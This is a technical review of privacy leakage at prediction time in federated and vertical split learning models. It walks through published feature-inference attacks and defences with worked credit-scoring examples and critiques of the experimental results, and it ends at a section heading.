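# Privacy at prediction time in federated and split models

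## How a federated model makes a prediction, and when a client can do it alone

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations holding it. Google proposed it in 2016 to improve a phone keyboard's suggestions without collecting what people type, and hospitals and banks have since adopted it for records they cannot easily pool. Usually a central server sends a starting model to a set of participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), and sends back only the changed parameters. The server averages these and sends out the result, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough.

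After a model is trained, someone runs it on a new record, which might describe a loan applicant, a patient or a half-typed message, and gets a prediction. Machine-learning papers call this step "inference", but they also use "inference attack" for methods of deducing private facts, so this report calls it "prediction". How private the record stays at this step depends mainly on who holds the model and who holds the facts about the person.

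### One applicant, two companies

*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that must decide whether to approve a credit card application. The bank knows the applicant's age and income, and a fintech company knows the same person's deposits and online shopping habits. These facts are called features. Only the bank has the labels, which are the right answers for past applications that a model needs for training.

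Suppose that, before the fintech company is involved, the bank teams up with a second bank. Both record age, income and the outcome of each application, but for different customers, so their tables have the same columns and different rows. This is horizontal federated learning. Millions of phones running the same keyboard are another example. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a US–UK prize challenge in which each of several health districts held the demographic details, social contacts and infection status of its own (synthetic) residents. Contestants trained models across the districts to predict a person's future risk of infection. After horizontal training, every client has a copy of the whole model.

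When the bank works with the fintech company instead, their tables cover the same customers but have different columns. This is called vertical federated learning. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of WeBank, a Chinese bank that works with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers. The party that holds the labels, asks for predictions and receives them is the active party, and a party that only contributes features is a passive party.

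Neither company has the whole model. The fintech company has a part that reads deposits and purchases, and the bank has a part that reads age and income. The bank usually also holds a final part that turns the two outputs into a decision. In a split model like this, different parties run different parts, and the numbers that one part sends to the next are called activations. Parties can also split a model without dividing the features. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes split learning as a setup in which one party typically holds all the data and others run some of the model's layers, so that the data holder has less to compute.

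Liu and colleagues set the two forms of federated learning side by side. The last row is the one that matters for prediction.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| The parties' data differ in | people | features |
| Who takes part | many devices, or a few organisations | a few organisations |
| What they exchange in training | model parameters | intermediate results |
| What each keeps to itself | its data | its data and its part of the model |
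| What each ends up with | the shared model | its own part |
| Joint prediction needed? | no | yes |

They add that the comparison covers conventional cases and that some newer systems depart from it.

### The case for predicting locally

People who work on horizontal federated learning argue that it is private at prediction time because the client has the whole model and the whole new record. The client can run the model on the record by itself, so nothing about the record leaves the device, not even the fact that a prediction took place.

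Proponents of federated learning have made a similar argument from the start. In *Federated Learning* (2017), Google research scientists McMahan and Ramage promised smarter models, lower latency and less power consumption, "all while ensuring privacy", and pointed out that a phone can use its improved model immediately. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes a working example in Gboard, Google's keyboard. When someone types "Let's eat at Charlie's", the keyboard may offer a web search for nearby restaurants of that name. A baseline model proposes the suggestions, and a second model, trained with federated learning, filters them. Gboard's engineers credited the combination of federated training and on-device prediction with "enhancing user privacy".

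Among newer surveys, Bourgerie and colleagues also write that each participant receives the jointly trained model and can use it independently on local data. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) lists real-time decisions on the device, without a cloud service, as an advantage, though for speed.

Local prediction keeps the new record private without cryptography, because the client sends no message that could be intercepted and has no partner it must trust. In this respect it is safer than federated training, during which each client's updates leave the device. Bourgerie and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers rebuilt training images from such updates, pixel for pixel.

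The argument holds only if the client has the whole model and the whole record, and many common arrangements fail at least one of these conditions. In split learning, the client has the record but only some of the layers, so it must send activations to whoever runs the rest. The bank in the credit card example has neither the fintech company's columns nor the part of the model that uses them. Bourgerie and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which several parties each hold a piece of one large graph, such as a social network. A prediction about one person can depend on that person's connections, and if some of those are in another party's piece, the parties have to exchange information to make the prediction.

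The bank could use a model that reads only age and income, and researchers have looked for ways to make such models almost as accurate as the joint model. Otherwise, the bank has to ask the joint model's other participants for help with the prediction.

### A joint prediction, step by step

Before making any predictions, the two companies need to know which customers they share. They normally find out through private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals which record IDs appear on both lists and nothing about the others. A prediction then takes four steps.

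1. The bank sends the fintech company a request containing the applicant's record ID. No features travel at this point, though the request itself lets the company know that this customer is dealing with the bank. The bank typically pays by the query, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*.
2. Each company looks up its own features and runs its own part of the model on them. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Say the bank's two features come to 0.4 and the fintech company's two come to −1.1.
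3. One party combines the partial results. Here the sum is −0.7, and the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = −0.7, gives about 0.33.
4. The bank receives the result, usually as confidence scores, one probability per class: 0.33 for approval and 0.67 for refusal. It then makes its decision.

Bourgerie and colleagues write the general case, with K parties, as

ŷ = f(φ₁(x₁), …, φ_K(x_K)),

where x_k stands for the features that party k holds, φ_k for its part of the model, f for the final step and ŷ for the prediction. In the logistic regression, f is a fixed formula. In a neural network it is often a further trained part, and the active party usually holds it.

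Systems differ most in the third step. In the simplest version, the fintech company sends its partial result straight to the bank, which combines it with its own. Other systems put a coordinator between them, such as a commercial federated-learning platform. The coordinator that Huang and colleagues describe joins the two sets of activations end to end and forwards them to the bank, which runs the final part of the model, so the bank still sees all the activations. *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes a coordinator that both companies trust and that computes the scores itself. The bank then never sees the fintech company's activations, but the coordinator sees both companies' activations.

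The need for fast predictions limits how the parties can protect the exchange. Huang and colleagues give the example of card fraud, where the bank has the transaction records and a payment provider has signals about the customer's behaviour and device. The bank must approve or decline each payment within a strict time limit, even when requests arrive in bursts during a shopping festival, so a protocol that takes minutes is too slow, however private it is.

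### Who the attacker is

Studies of leakage at prediction time make different assumptions about what the attacker knows, and their results are easy to misread if you don't know those assumptions.

The usual attacker is honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest"), meaning it follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn more from what it receives. This is a realistic worry between two companies under contract, since a bank can do extra calculations on scores it has legitimately bought without its partner noticing. A malicious party breaks the protocol. Huang and colleagues studied a passive party that tampers with its own data and part of the model, and found that the accuracy of the active party's predictions fell by 34.49% on average. This attack harms correctness, and privacy studies mostly leave it aside.

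A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, including the other party's, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs. The white-box assumption is uncontroversial in horizontal learning, where every client holds the parameters, but debatable in vertical learning. Luo and colleagues give the bank the fintech company's parameters, arguing that the bank needs them to make correct and interpretable decisions. Liu and colleagues classify the same arrangement as a relaxation of the basic security requirements. A result against a white-box bank may therefore not apply to a partnership in which the fintech company keeps its part of the model secret.

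Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* that, unlike someone probing an ordinary model, a black-box attacker in a vertical system cannot control the other party's features, but may see activations, which an ordinary user never does. Many of these attackers train a shadow model to imitate the target model or the other party's part of it, often on a small set of similar data from elsewhere, and then study this copy as if it were the original.

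Attackers can also collude by pooling what each of them has received. In the extreme case that Luo and colleagues consider, all parties but one work against the remaining one. With only two companies, this is the normal situation, because the bank is the only other party.

### Activations, scores and the finished model

Any of these attackers has three things to work from. The activations are the most direct, because each set is a transformation of one identifiable person's features. Yu and colleagues consider them easier to reverse than the parameter updates in horizontal learning, which blend many records over many steps. Liu and colleagues report a proof that a partner with no prior knowledge of the data cannot exactly recover private features from unencrypted exchanges. But an approximate figure for someone's deposits may be enough for an attacker, and companies that have built a model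 together usually know something about each other's data. Luo and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the bank knows the names, types and value ranges of the fintech company's features.

The parties can hide activations in two main ways, secure computation and trusted hardware. Secure computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. In one such method, secret sharing, each party holds a random-looking share of a number, and only the combined shares reveal it. In another, homomorphic encryption, a party does arithmetic on values it cannot decrypt. Trusted hardware is a processor with a sealed-off area, called an enclave, that protects the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine. The parties can send their values into the enclave and let only the result out.

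Neither method hides the score from the party that asked for it, because the purpose is to deliver it. Liu and colleagues rank vertical systems by how much they protect. At the basic level, data and model parts stay with their owners but activations travel unencrypted; at the strictest, the parties see only the final result. Luo and colleagues argue that even then the result must contain information about the private features, because the parties computed it from them. In the worked example, the bank can convert 0.33 back to −0.7, subtract its own 0.4 and get the fintech company's −1.1. How much it can then infer about the deposits depends on the model and on how many features are hidden. Yu and colleagues therefore consider even the strictest systems vulnerable to input reconstruction if nothing restricts access to the prediction service. According to Madabushi and colleagues, protection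 during training does not help either, because the attacker uses the scores that the system releases afterwards.

Predicting locally does not stop the finished model from leaking information about the people in its training data. In the earlier example of two banks that trained a horizontal model together, each bank has the whole model, so neither sees the other's new applicants. But the parameters reflect the past customers of both banks, and each bank can examine its copy as a white-box attacker for as long as it likes, with unlimited queries and no monitoring. Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi (2024) explain in *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* that a client can try to infer other clients' data from the global model because that model is meant to reflect the data of all of them.

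The two main attacks of this sort are model inversion, which reconstructs what the training data looked like, and membership inference, which determines whether a particular record was in it. Trained models can leak whole images and snippets of text, according to NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*. In a briefing that otherwise favours keeping data where it is, the European Union (2025) warns against assuming that the resulting models are anonymous. Yu and colleagues note that averaging many clients' updates gives some protection, because it makes any one client's data harder to single out. They also think membership inference is irrelevant in vertical learning, where each party has already learned which customers are in the training set by matching record IDs.

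The standard protection for people in the training data is differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. In horizontal learning, each client can add a little random noise to its update before the server averages the updates. The noise reduces accuracy, and NIST warns that the loss can be significant for large neural networks.

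## What mathematics shows about the information in a single prediction

In the credit card example, the bank could calculate the fintech company's contribution, −1.1, from the score. That is one number for two hidden features, the applicant's deposits and online purchases, so the bank cannot tell which combination produced it. But if the model has more than two classes, the bank gets several numbers about the same applicant. Luo and colleagues worked out how many it needs to recover the hidden features exactly.

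The analysis assumes that the companies compute each prediction with a secure protocol, so the computation reveals only the scores to the bank. The bank also knows its own features and, as a white-box attacker, all the model's weights.

### Solving for the hidden features

Suppose the bank sorts applicants into three classes, say approve, review and refuse. A logistic regression then has a separate set of weights, and so a separate weighted total, z_k, for each class k. The softmax formula converts the totals for all c classes into scores:

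v_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_c))

The bank would like to recover the totals, because each one is a simple sum involving the hidden features. It can't do so directly. Adding the same amount to every total multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so many different sets of totals give the same scores. Taking logarithms isolates the missing piece:

ln v_k = z_k − ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_c))

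The bank doesn't know the last term, but it is the same for every class, so it disappears when the bank subtracts one class's logarithm from the next:

ln v_k − ln v_(k+1) = z_k − z_(k+1)

The bank can calculate how much of the gap between the two totals comes from its own features and subtract that amount. This leaves a linear equation whose only unknowns are the hidden features. Each pair of neighbouring classes gives one such equation, so c classes give c − 1 equations.

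Luo and colleagues conclude that this "equality-solving" attack recovers the exact values of the hidden features if there are at most c − 1 of them. The equations must also be independent. If the weights for purchases were exactly twice those for deposits in every class, the bank would learn only a combination of the two, no matter how many classes there were.

Their worked example has three classes and these weights:

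| | Age | Income | Deposits | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| Class 2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Class 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

The applicant is 25 and has an income of 2,000, deposits of 8,000 and an average of 3 online purchases. The model returns the scores 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. The bank, which doesn't know the deposits or the purchases, takes logarithms and finds a gap of 2.334 between classes 1 and 2 and a gap of 0.539 between classes 2 and 3. Age and income account for −0.1 of the 2.334 and for 2.05 of the 0.539. Subtracting these leaves

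0.0003 × deposits + 0.01 × purchases = 2.434

−0.0002 × deposits + 0.03 × purchases = −1.511

Tripling the upper equation and subtracting the lower one eliminates purchases and leaves 0.0011 × deposits = 8.813. The bank estimates deposits of about 8,012 and, substituting back, about 3.05 purchases. The small errors come only from keeping three decimal places of the scores. Coarser rounding changes the logarithms more, so it is an obvious defence to test.

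The bank needs no data about other applicants or typical account balances for this calculation, so it could do it with the first score it receives. A model with eleven classes would expose up to ten hidden features this way, while an approve-or-refuse model would expose one. Luo and colleagues therefore advise companies to compare the number of classes with the number of features they contribute before they start working together.

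### More hidden features than equations

If there are more unknowns than equations, infinitely many combinations fit the scores, and the attacker has to pick one. Suppose that the model has two classes, that the fintech company has rescaled its two features to run from 0 to 1, and that the bank has worked out that

3 × deposits + 4 × purchases = 2.5

Luo and colleagues use the minimum-norm estimate, which is the solution whose squared values have the smallest sum. Here it is 0.3 for deposits and 0.4 for purchases. The method is quick, but there is no reason to expect the true values to be small.

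They also derive a limit on its error: the average squared error per feature is at most twice the average of the squared hidden values. For their four real datasets the limit comes to 0.60, 0.14, 0.45 and 0.34. These figures are less informative than they look. A bank that ignored the scores and guessed 0.5 for everything could never have an average squared error above 0.25, so three of the four limits don't show that the attack beats a blind guess. (A tighter argument halves all four, but the largest is then 0.30, which is still above 0.25.)

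Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, found better estimates for the same white-box attacker by using the known range of each hidden feature. In the example, both features lie between 0 and 1, so the true values must lie on the line segment from (0, 0.625) to (0.833, 0). The attacker can minimise the worst possible error by choosing the Chebyshev centre of the possible answers, which is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all of them. On a line segment, this is the midpoint.

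| Estimate | Deposits | Purchases | Largest possible distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 0.5 for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Minimum norm | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Solution nearest to 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Chebyshev centre | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

With many hidden features, the set of possible answers has too many corners to calculate its Chebyshev centre exactly, so Rassouli and colleagues use approximations. One of these is the possible answer closest to guessing 0.5 for every hidden feature. They prove that this estimate is never less accurate than guessing 0.5, for any applicant and any distribution of the hidden features. The scores therefore can't make this attacker less accurate, but the proof doesn't show how much they help.

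The fintech company can work out part of its exposure in advance. Rassouli and colleagues give an exact formula for the average error of the minimum-norm estimate, and upper and lower limits that the company can calculate before training from its own data and the number of classes. These results apply only to an attacker who treats each applicant separately and knows nothing about how the hidden features are distributed. Such an attacker gains nothing from collecting more scores, because each new applicant adds as many unknowns as the last. An attacker who can learn from many predictions how deposits tend to vary with age and income can do better, but how much better has to be measured by experiment.

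### What a decision tree gives away

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests that each compare one feature with a threshold, and every path ends in a class. The tree returns only that class, with a score of 1, so the bank has no useful logarithms. Luo and colleagues' "path-restriction" attack instead rules out the paths that the applicant cannot have taken.

The example tree has five paths. The bank knows that the applicant is 25 and has an income of 2,000, and the tree has returned class 1.

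1. The tree begins by comparing the applicant's age with 30. The bank knows the answer and rules out the two paths for older applicants.
2. The next test compares deposits with 5,000. The bank doesn't know the answer and keeps both branches.
3. The low-deposit branch has one more test, on a feature that the bank holds, so the bank can rule out one of its two endings. Two paths are left.
4. The high-deposit path ends in class 1 and the remaining low-deposit path does not. The result was class 1, so the applicant's deposits must be above 5,000.

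The bank learns a range here instead of an exact value. If several paths had survived, it would have had to choose one at random. But this attack needs only the predicted class, so withholding the confidence scores would not stop it.

Neither attack carries over easily to larger models. A random forest takes a vote among many trees, and if 40 of 100 trees vote for a class, about 10^28 different sets of trees could have cast those votes. A neural network passes the features through several non-linear layers, so the bank no longer has linear equations to solve. For these models, Luo and colleagues instead used an attack that trains a separate neural network on accumulated predictions, and the evidence for it is experimental.

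### When the bank knows less

All these attacks assume that the bank knows the fintech company's weights, which many partnerships would keep secret. Rassouli and colleagues asked what a bank could do without knowing the weights (the black-box setting), and answered this for the case where the fintech company holds a single feature.

After subtracting its own contribution from each prediction, the bank has a number of the form ω × x + b for each customer, where x is the hidden feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ω and b are unknown. With enough customers, some will have x close to 0 and some close to 1. If the bank knows that ω and b are both positive, it can assume that the smallest number belongs to someone with x = 0 and the largest to someone with x = 1, and place everyone else in proportion. If the numbers run from 0.2 to 2.2, for example, a customer with 1.2 gets an estimate of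 0.5. Rassouli and colleagues prove that the average squared error of these estimates shrinks towards zero as the number of predictions grows, even though the bank knows only the signs of ω and b and not their values.

How soon this happens depends on how common extreme customers are. If 1% of customers are within 0.05 of the top, a bank has a 37% chance of seeing none of them in 100 predictions, and a chance below 1% in 500. The bank also needs to know the range its customers actually cover. If the range for deposits runs to 10 million but the largest deposit is 200,000, the bank will overestimate everyone's deposits about fiftyfold.

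If the bank doesn't know the signs, and some customers' numbers are positive while others are negative, it gets two mirror-image reconstructions, x and 1 − x, and cannot tell which is right. Rassouli and colleagues suggest that a public statistic, such as the population's average age, might show which one is correct. They describe the problem as open for a bank that faces several hidden features and has no outside data. A bank that already knows some customers' hidden features can use them to estimate the weights, and then attack as in the white-box setting.

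Rassouli and colleagues also show that the fintech company can disguise its weights and still give the bank exact scores by mixing its columns in a secret, reversible way before training. The model returns the same scores, but the bank's equations now give the mixed columns instead of the real ones. The mixture that maximises the bank's squared error just reverses the sign of every feature, and a bank that expects values between 0 and 1 would spot that immediately. A large squared error therefore does not show that the features are safe.

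*Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Varasteh, 2023) considers a bank that knows the weights but hasn't received a score for a particular person. The bank trains a separate classifier on its own features and labels, uses it to estimate the missing score, and puts the estimate into the same equations. Varasteh proves that the resulting error equals that of the ordinary attack plus a term that depends on how far the estimated score is from the real one. This extends the risk to people the bank has never asked about, including everyone in the training data.

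## Experiments that recover hidden features from released scores

The bank can solve exactly for the fintech company's features only if the model is simple and has more classes than the company has features. A neural network is not simple enough, and the approve-or-refuse model in the credit card example has too few classes if the company contributes two or more features. Researchers have built two attacks for such cases. Both guess the hidden features, run the finished model on the guess, and correct the guess until the output resembles the score the bank received. Luo and colleagues train a neural network to do the guessing, using thousands of past predictions. Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags (2022) work on one prediction at a time in *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction*.

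In both studies the attacker is an honest-but-curious bank. It sees its own features and the scores but not the activations, because a secure protocol or a trusted coordinator hides them.

### Learning from many predictions

A bank that uses a joint model for a month collects many scores. The attack by Luo and colleagues, the generative regression network, uses these scores to train a second network, called the generator. In their example, the joint model returned a score of 0.7 for an applicant aged 25 with an income of 2,000.

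1. The bank gives the generator the applicant's age and income, plus two random numbers.
2. The generator outputs a guess at the hidden features, say deposits of 2,000 and 2 online purchases.
3. The bank runs its copy of the joint model on the real age and income and the guessed deposits and purchases. The model returns 0.5.
4. The bank calculates how the generator's weights would have to change to bring 0.5 closer to 0.7, and changes them slightly. The joint model's weights stay fixed.

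The bank repeats these steps many times for all its past applicants. It then runs the trained generator once more on them and keeps the output as its estimates. The generator receives no real deposit figures. A penalty discourages guesses that vary too widely, and the random numbers, which change in every round, lead it to different solutions.

Step 4 works only if a small change in the input produces a small, measurable change in the score. This is true of logistic regressions and neural networks but not of random forests, whose trees only check whether a feature is above or below a threshold. To attack a forest, the bank makes up records that cover the whole range of possible values, collects the forest's predictions for them, trains a neural network to imitate those predictions, and attacks that network instead.

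Luo and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets, which cover a bank's telephone marketing, credit card customers, faults in electric drives ("Drive") and the popularity of news articles. Each has between 30,000 and 58,509 records and between 2 and 11 classes. They rescaled every feature to between 0 and 1, trained the models on the pooled data, gave the finished models to the attacker, and hid between 10% and 60% of the columns. They measured error as the average squared difference between the guessed and true values, per hidden feature.

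The error grew with the share of hidden columns, but even with 60% hidden it stayed well below that of random guessing. The most detailed figures are for a logistic regression on the bank marketing data, with 8 of the 20 features hidden. Luo and colleagues removed one component of the attack at a time to measure how much each contributed.

| Version of the attack | Error |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.1216 |
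| Without the penalty on varied guesses | 0.1474 |
| Without the random numbers | 0.1514 |
| Without the bank's own features | 0.1705 |
| Without the generator | 0.2862 |
| Random guessing | 0.2459 |

The complete attack halves the error of random guessing, but random guessing is a weak baseline. Rassouli and colleagues prove that the error of any random guess equals the error of always guessing its average, plus the variance of the guess. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, so an attacker who always guesses 0.5 instead lowers the error by that amount without using any scores.

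This correction lowers the baseline for the bank marketing result from 0.2459 to about 0.163. (Luo and colleagues also used a second random guesser, which draws from a bell curve around 0.5. If the figure comes from that one, the corrected baseline is about 0.183.) The attack's advantage of 0.124 then shrinks by half to two-thirds, to between 0.04 and 0.06. Suppose that deposits run from 0 to 100,000 and are as hard to guess as the average hidden feature. The attack's typical error would be about 35,000, compared with 40,000 to 43,000 for a bank that always guesses 50,000.

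Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to the generator learning how the hidden features relate to the bank's own. For a two-class logistic regression, it can't learn all of this relationship. Each score reveals one weighted sum of the hidden features, so many scores show how that sum tends to vary with age and income, but not how it divides between deposits and purchases. A generator that overestimates the deposits' share can match the scores just as well as one that gets the division right. Models with more classes reveal more sums. A neural network may also narrow the possibilities, because its response to each feature is not a straight line. This would fit Luo and colleagues' finding that the attack worked better against neural networks than against logistic regressions or forests.

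### Searching for one applicant's features

Jiang and colleagues object that a bank might need weeks or months to collect enough predictions to train a generator. Their gradient-based attack needs no training. The bank starts by guessing that all of one applicant's hidden features are zero, runs the joint model, and compares the result with the real score. It then adjusts its guesses slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats until the two scores match.

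Luo and colleagues had tried something similar when they removed the generator, and their error of 0.2862 was worse than random guessing. They explain that the guesses tended to drift to extreme values because nothing constrained them. Jiang and colleagues search only among values that the features can take.

They tested the attack on the bank marketing and Drive data and on two more public datasets, one of a robot's ultrasound readings and one of satellite measurements of land. Against logistic regressions, the error was zero whenever there were fewer hidden features than classes, as expected from the mathematics. With more hidden features, the error was mostly lower than with equality solving. The largest improvements were on the Drive and satellite data with 90% of the features hidden, where the error was a third to half as large.

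Rassouli and colleagues attribute most of this gain to restricting the estimates to the range from 0 to 1. Equality solving can return values outside that range, and Luo and colleagues did not correct them. Moving each such value to the nearest limit requires no extra information, and it made equality solving more accurate in the tests by Rassouli and colleagues.

The same tests included the attacker who always guesses 0.5. On the bank marketing data, the satellite data and a synthetic dataset, this attacker did better than both equality solving and the gradient-based attack in most settings. The features in the satellite and synthetic data cluster around 0.5, which favours this guess, and Rassouli and colleagues stress that the ranking of attacks depends on the data. Still, neither published attack is guaranteed to beat a guess that ignores the score. Two of the estimates that Rassouli and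 colleagues propose for logistic regression have that guarantee, and their experiments agreed with it.

The earlier example with two hidden features shows why the gradient-based attack can do so poorly. The bank knows that 3 × deposits + 4 × purchases = 2.5, with both features between 0 and 1. The search starts with both at zero, and the bank can tell from the score only that the sum is too low. Jiang and colleagues use an optimiser called Adam, which scales the step for each value separately, so both values rise at the same speed until the sum is right, at about 0.36 each. The bank gets the same estimate for deposits and purchases, whatever their real values are. In the worst case this estimate is 0.60 away from the real values, no better than guessing 0.5 for both, while the Chebyshev centre is never more than 0.52 away.

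Jiang and colleagues compared their gradient-based attack with the generator on neural networks. Each company's part of the model had two hidden layers of eight neurons, and the attacker had 100 predictions. The gradient-based attack had the lower error for every share of hidden features. But 100 predictions are very few for a generator. Luo and colleagues used 10,000 to 50,000 on their synthetic datasets to study the effect of collecting more, and the error fell as the number rose. Jiang and colleagues also varied the number, from 1 to 1,000, and found the generator less accurate when it had few predictions. Their results are good evidence that the gradient-based attack suits a bank with few predictions, but they don't show which attack is better for a bank with tens of thousands.

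They also reported a second measure, attack accuracy, for which they trained a separate classifier on the hidden features and counted how often it put the real and the reconstructed features in the same class. A reconstruction can score well on this measure and still be far off on someone's deposits. Jiang and colleagues point out that the measure can also understate the risk, because if the hidden features have no connection with the label, it stays near chance however good the reconstruction is. They add that the average squared error gives little information about individual features, and that their results do not amount to "a complete defeat of privacy" in vertical learning.

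### Attacking without the other company's weights

Both attacks need a copy of the joint model, and the fintech company may refuse to share its part. Jiang and colleagues therefore designed a black-box version, in which the bank first builds a shadow model of the missing part. To do this, the bank needs a few people whose hidden features it already knows. They suggest colluding with some of the bank's own employees who are also customers of the fintech company. The bank adjusts the shadow model until it reproduces the scores these people received, then runs the gradient-based search with the shadow model in place of the real one.

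The number of known people the black-box attack needs depends on how many features are hidden. In a logistic regression, the company's part has one weight per feature and class, and each known person supplies one score per class, so the bank can work out the weights with as many people as there are hidden features. To be safe, Jiang and colleagues based this threshold on the total number of features, which is 20 for the bank marketing data and 24 for the robot data. With that many people, the black-box attack was almost as accurate as the white-box one. With a quarter as many, 5 or 6 people, the attack gave results they call satisfactory.

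For neural networks, the estimated threshold is the number of unknown weights divided by the number of classes. On the satellite and Drive data, a quarter of this threshold was fewer than 25 people, and the error was close to that of the white-box attack.

The second figure depends heavily on the size of the networks. With two layers of eight neurons, the company's part has only about 400 to 600 weights. With layers of 600, 300 and 100 neurons, like the network that Luo and colleagues attacked, it would have about 240,000. The same formula would then require about 22,000 known people on the Drive data. Even a quarter of that is 5,500, and although a bank could find 25 cooperative employees, it could not find thousands. The formula is only a rough guide, and Jiang and colleagues expect non-linear layers to raise the real requirement.

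They tested two further obstacles. If the bank doesn't know the structure of the missing part, a shadow network with one or two hidden layers works about as well as the correct structure. A logistic regression is too simple to imitate a network, and a network with three hidden layers has more weights than a few records can determine. If the bank has no suitable people, it can use made-up records with random values, which lowered the attack's accuracy but left it well above random guessing. In practice, the bank could get scores for such records only if the fintech company held them too, so somebody would have to plant false customers in the company's database.

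Rassouli and colleagues consider this a relaxed version of the black-box problem, since the bank already knows some of the hidden values. Their own method for recovering a single hidden feature doesn't need that knowledge. When they hid the employment variation rate in the bank marketing data, the method's error approached zero within 100 predictions. That column describes the economy, not the customer, so many customers probably share its highest and lowest values, which makes it easy for this method to recover.

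### What makes a feature easy to recover

The number of classes has the clearest effect. On the Drive data, which have 11 classes, Luo and colleagues recovered the exact values of 10 hidden features, about a fifth of the 48 columns. On the news data, with 5 classes, the limit for exact recovery is 4 of 59 columns. When more features were hidden than these limits allow, equality solving also did better on Drive than on news.

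The same held for decision trees, where Luo and colleagues measured how often the attacker placed a hidden feature on the correct side of a threshold. Hiding more columns usually made this harder, but it made almost no difference on the Drive data. That data has 11 classes and only a few paths lead to each, so the predicted class alone rules out most of the tree. A tree also ignores columns that don't help it, so some of the extra hidden columns never appeared in it. For random forests, the generator placed more than 80% of the hidden features correctly on the bank marketing and Drive data when 10% of the columns were hidden.

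Luo and colleagues also calculated each hidden feature's average correlation with the bank's own features and with the scores. The generator was least accurate on the features with weak correlations, so an average error can hide large differences between features. In their example, a bank that infers a customer's deposits and shopping habits from income could be more confident about the deposits, because they are more closely related to income.

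Jiang and colleagues report the same pattern for the gradient-based attack, based on eight hidden features in each of two datasets. This is harder to explain because their attack processes one applicant at a time, so it cannot learn how features vary together. The pattern may instead come from the model's weights or from how widely each feature's values are spread, but sixteen features are too few to tell.

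Larger models are not consistently easier or harder to attack. Jiang and colleagues found that each additional hidden layer made their attack less accurate, while Luo and colleagues found neural networks more vulnerable than logistic regressions. The two studies used different attacks and very different network sizes, so both results may be right.

Both studies simulated a partnership by assigning some columns of public datasets to an imaginary partner and training the models in one place. All 48 columns of the Drive data come from the electric current of a drive, and all 24 columns of the robot data come from sensors on the same robot. These columns are probably more closely related than the records of a bank and a fintech company, which would make the generator look stronger than it would be in a real partnership. Exact recovery of a few hidden features from a model with many classes does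 not depend on such correlations, so it should carry over to any partnership that shares the weights and releases precise scores.

### The same attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both attacks to test new defences. Madabushi and colleagues tested their defence PRIVEE, published in December 2025, against only these two. They used larger and more varied data than the earlier studies, including handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and census records (Adult Income).

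Their results without any defence are useful as a check on the attacks. They write that the generative attack can "nearly perfectly recover" the hidden data from raw scores. The errors they report for it, at three levels of what they call attack strength, are these:

| Dataset | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.062 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.310 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.140 | 0.012 | 0.370 |
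| Drive | 0.139 | 0.133 | 0.222 |
| Adult Income | 0.229 | 0.232 | 0.351 |

If the features run from 0 to 1, as the limits in their gradient-based attack imply, an attacker who always answers 0.5 has an error of at most 0.25. The census results at 25% and 50% are close to 0.25, and three of the five results at 75% are above it. Only the CIFAR-100 error of 0.012 looks like near-perfect recovery, and it is hard to trust. On that dataset at 25% strength, the same attack's error falls from 0.140 to 0.013 when the scores are rounded to one decimal place, although rounding can only remove information. The MNIST figures are also inconsistent. In a separate experiment with 5 to 25 participants, the error without a defence was between 3.8 and 5.4, which is possible only if the guesses were far outside the range of the data.

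Madabushi and colleagues' implementation of the attack may explain some of this. They describe it as a generative network, but according to their list of settings, it starts from random numbers and adjusts the hidden features directly, with no generator to train. When Luo and colleagues tested the attack without the generator, the error more than doubled, from 0.1216 to 0.2862. The PRIVEE benchmark is therefore probably weaker than the attack it is named after, and a defence that withstands it has not yet been tested against the original.

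Madabushi and colleagues also extended the setting from two companies to as many as 25. With no defense in place, the error of the gradient-based attack on MNIST stayed at about 0.1 as the number of companies grew. The active party attacked alone in these experiments, and Madabushi and colleagues leave collusion to future work. Luo and colleagues treat colluders as a single attacker with a larger share of the columns, which suggests that collusion would help mainly by leaving fewer features hidden.

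PRIVEE cites a 2024 attack on ensembles of decision trees but does not test against it. It also leaves out the estimates by Rassouli and colleagues, available since 2022. Two of these provably never do worse than guessing 0.5, and they would probably have been a harder test for PRIVEE's logistic regressions.

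## Experiments on the values exchanged inside a split model

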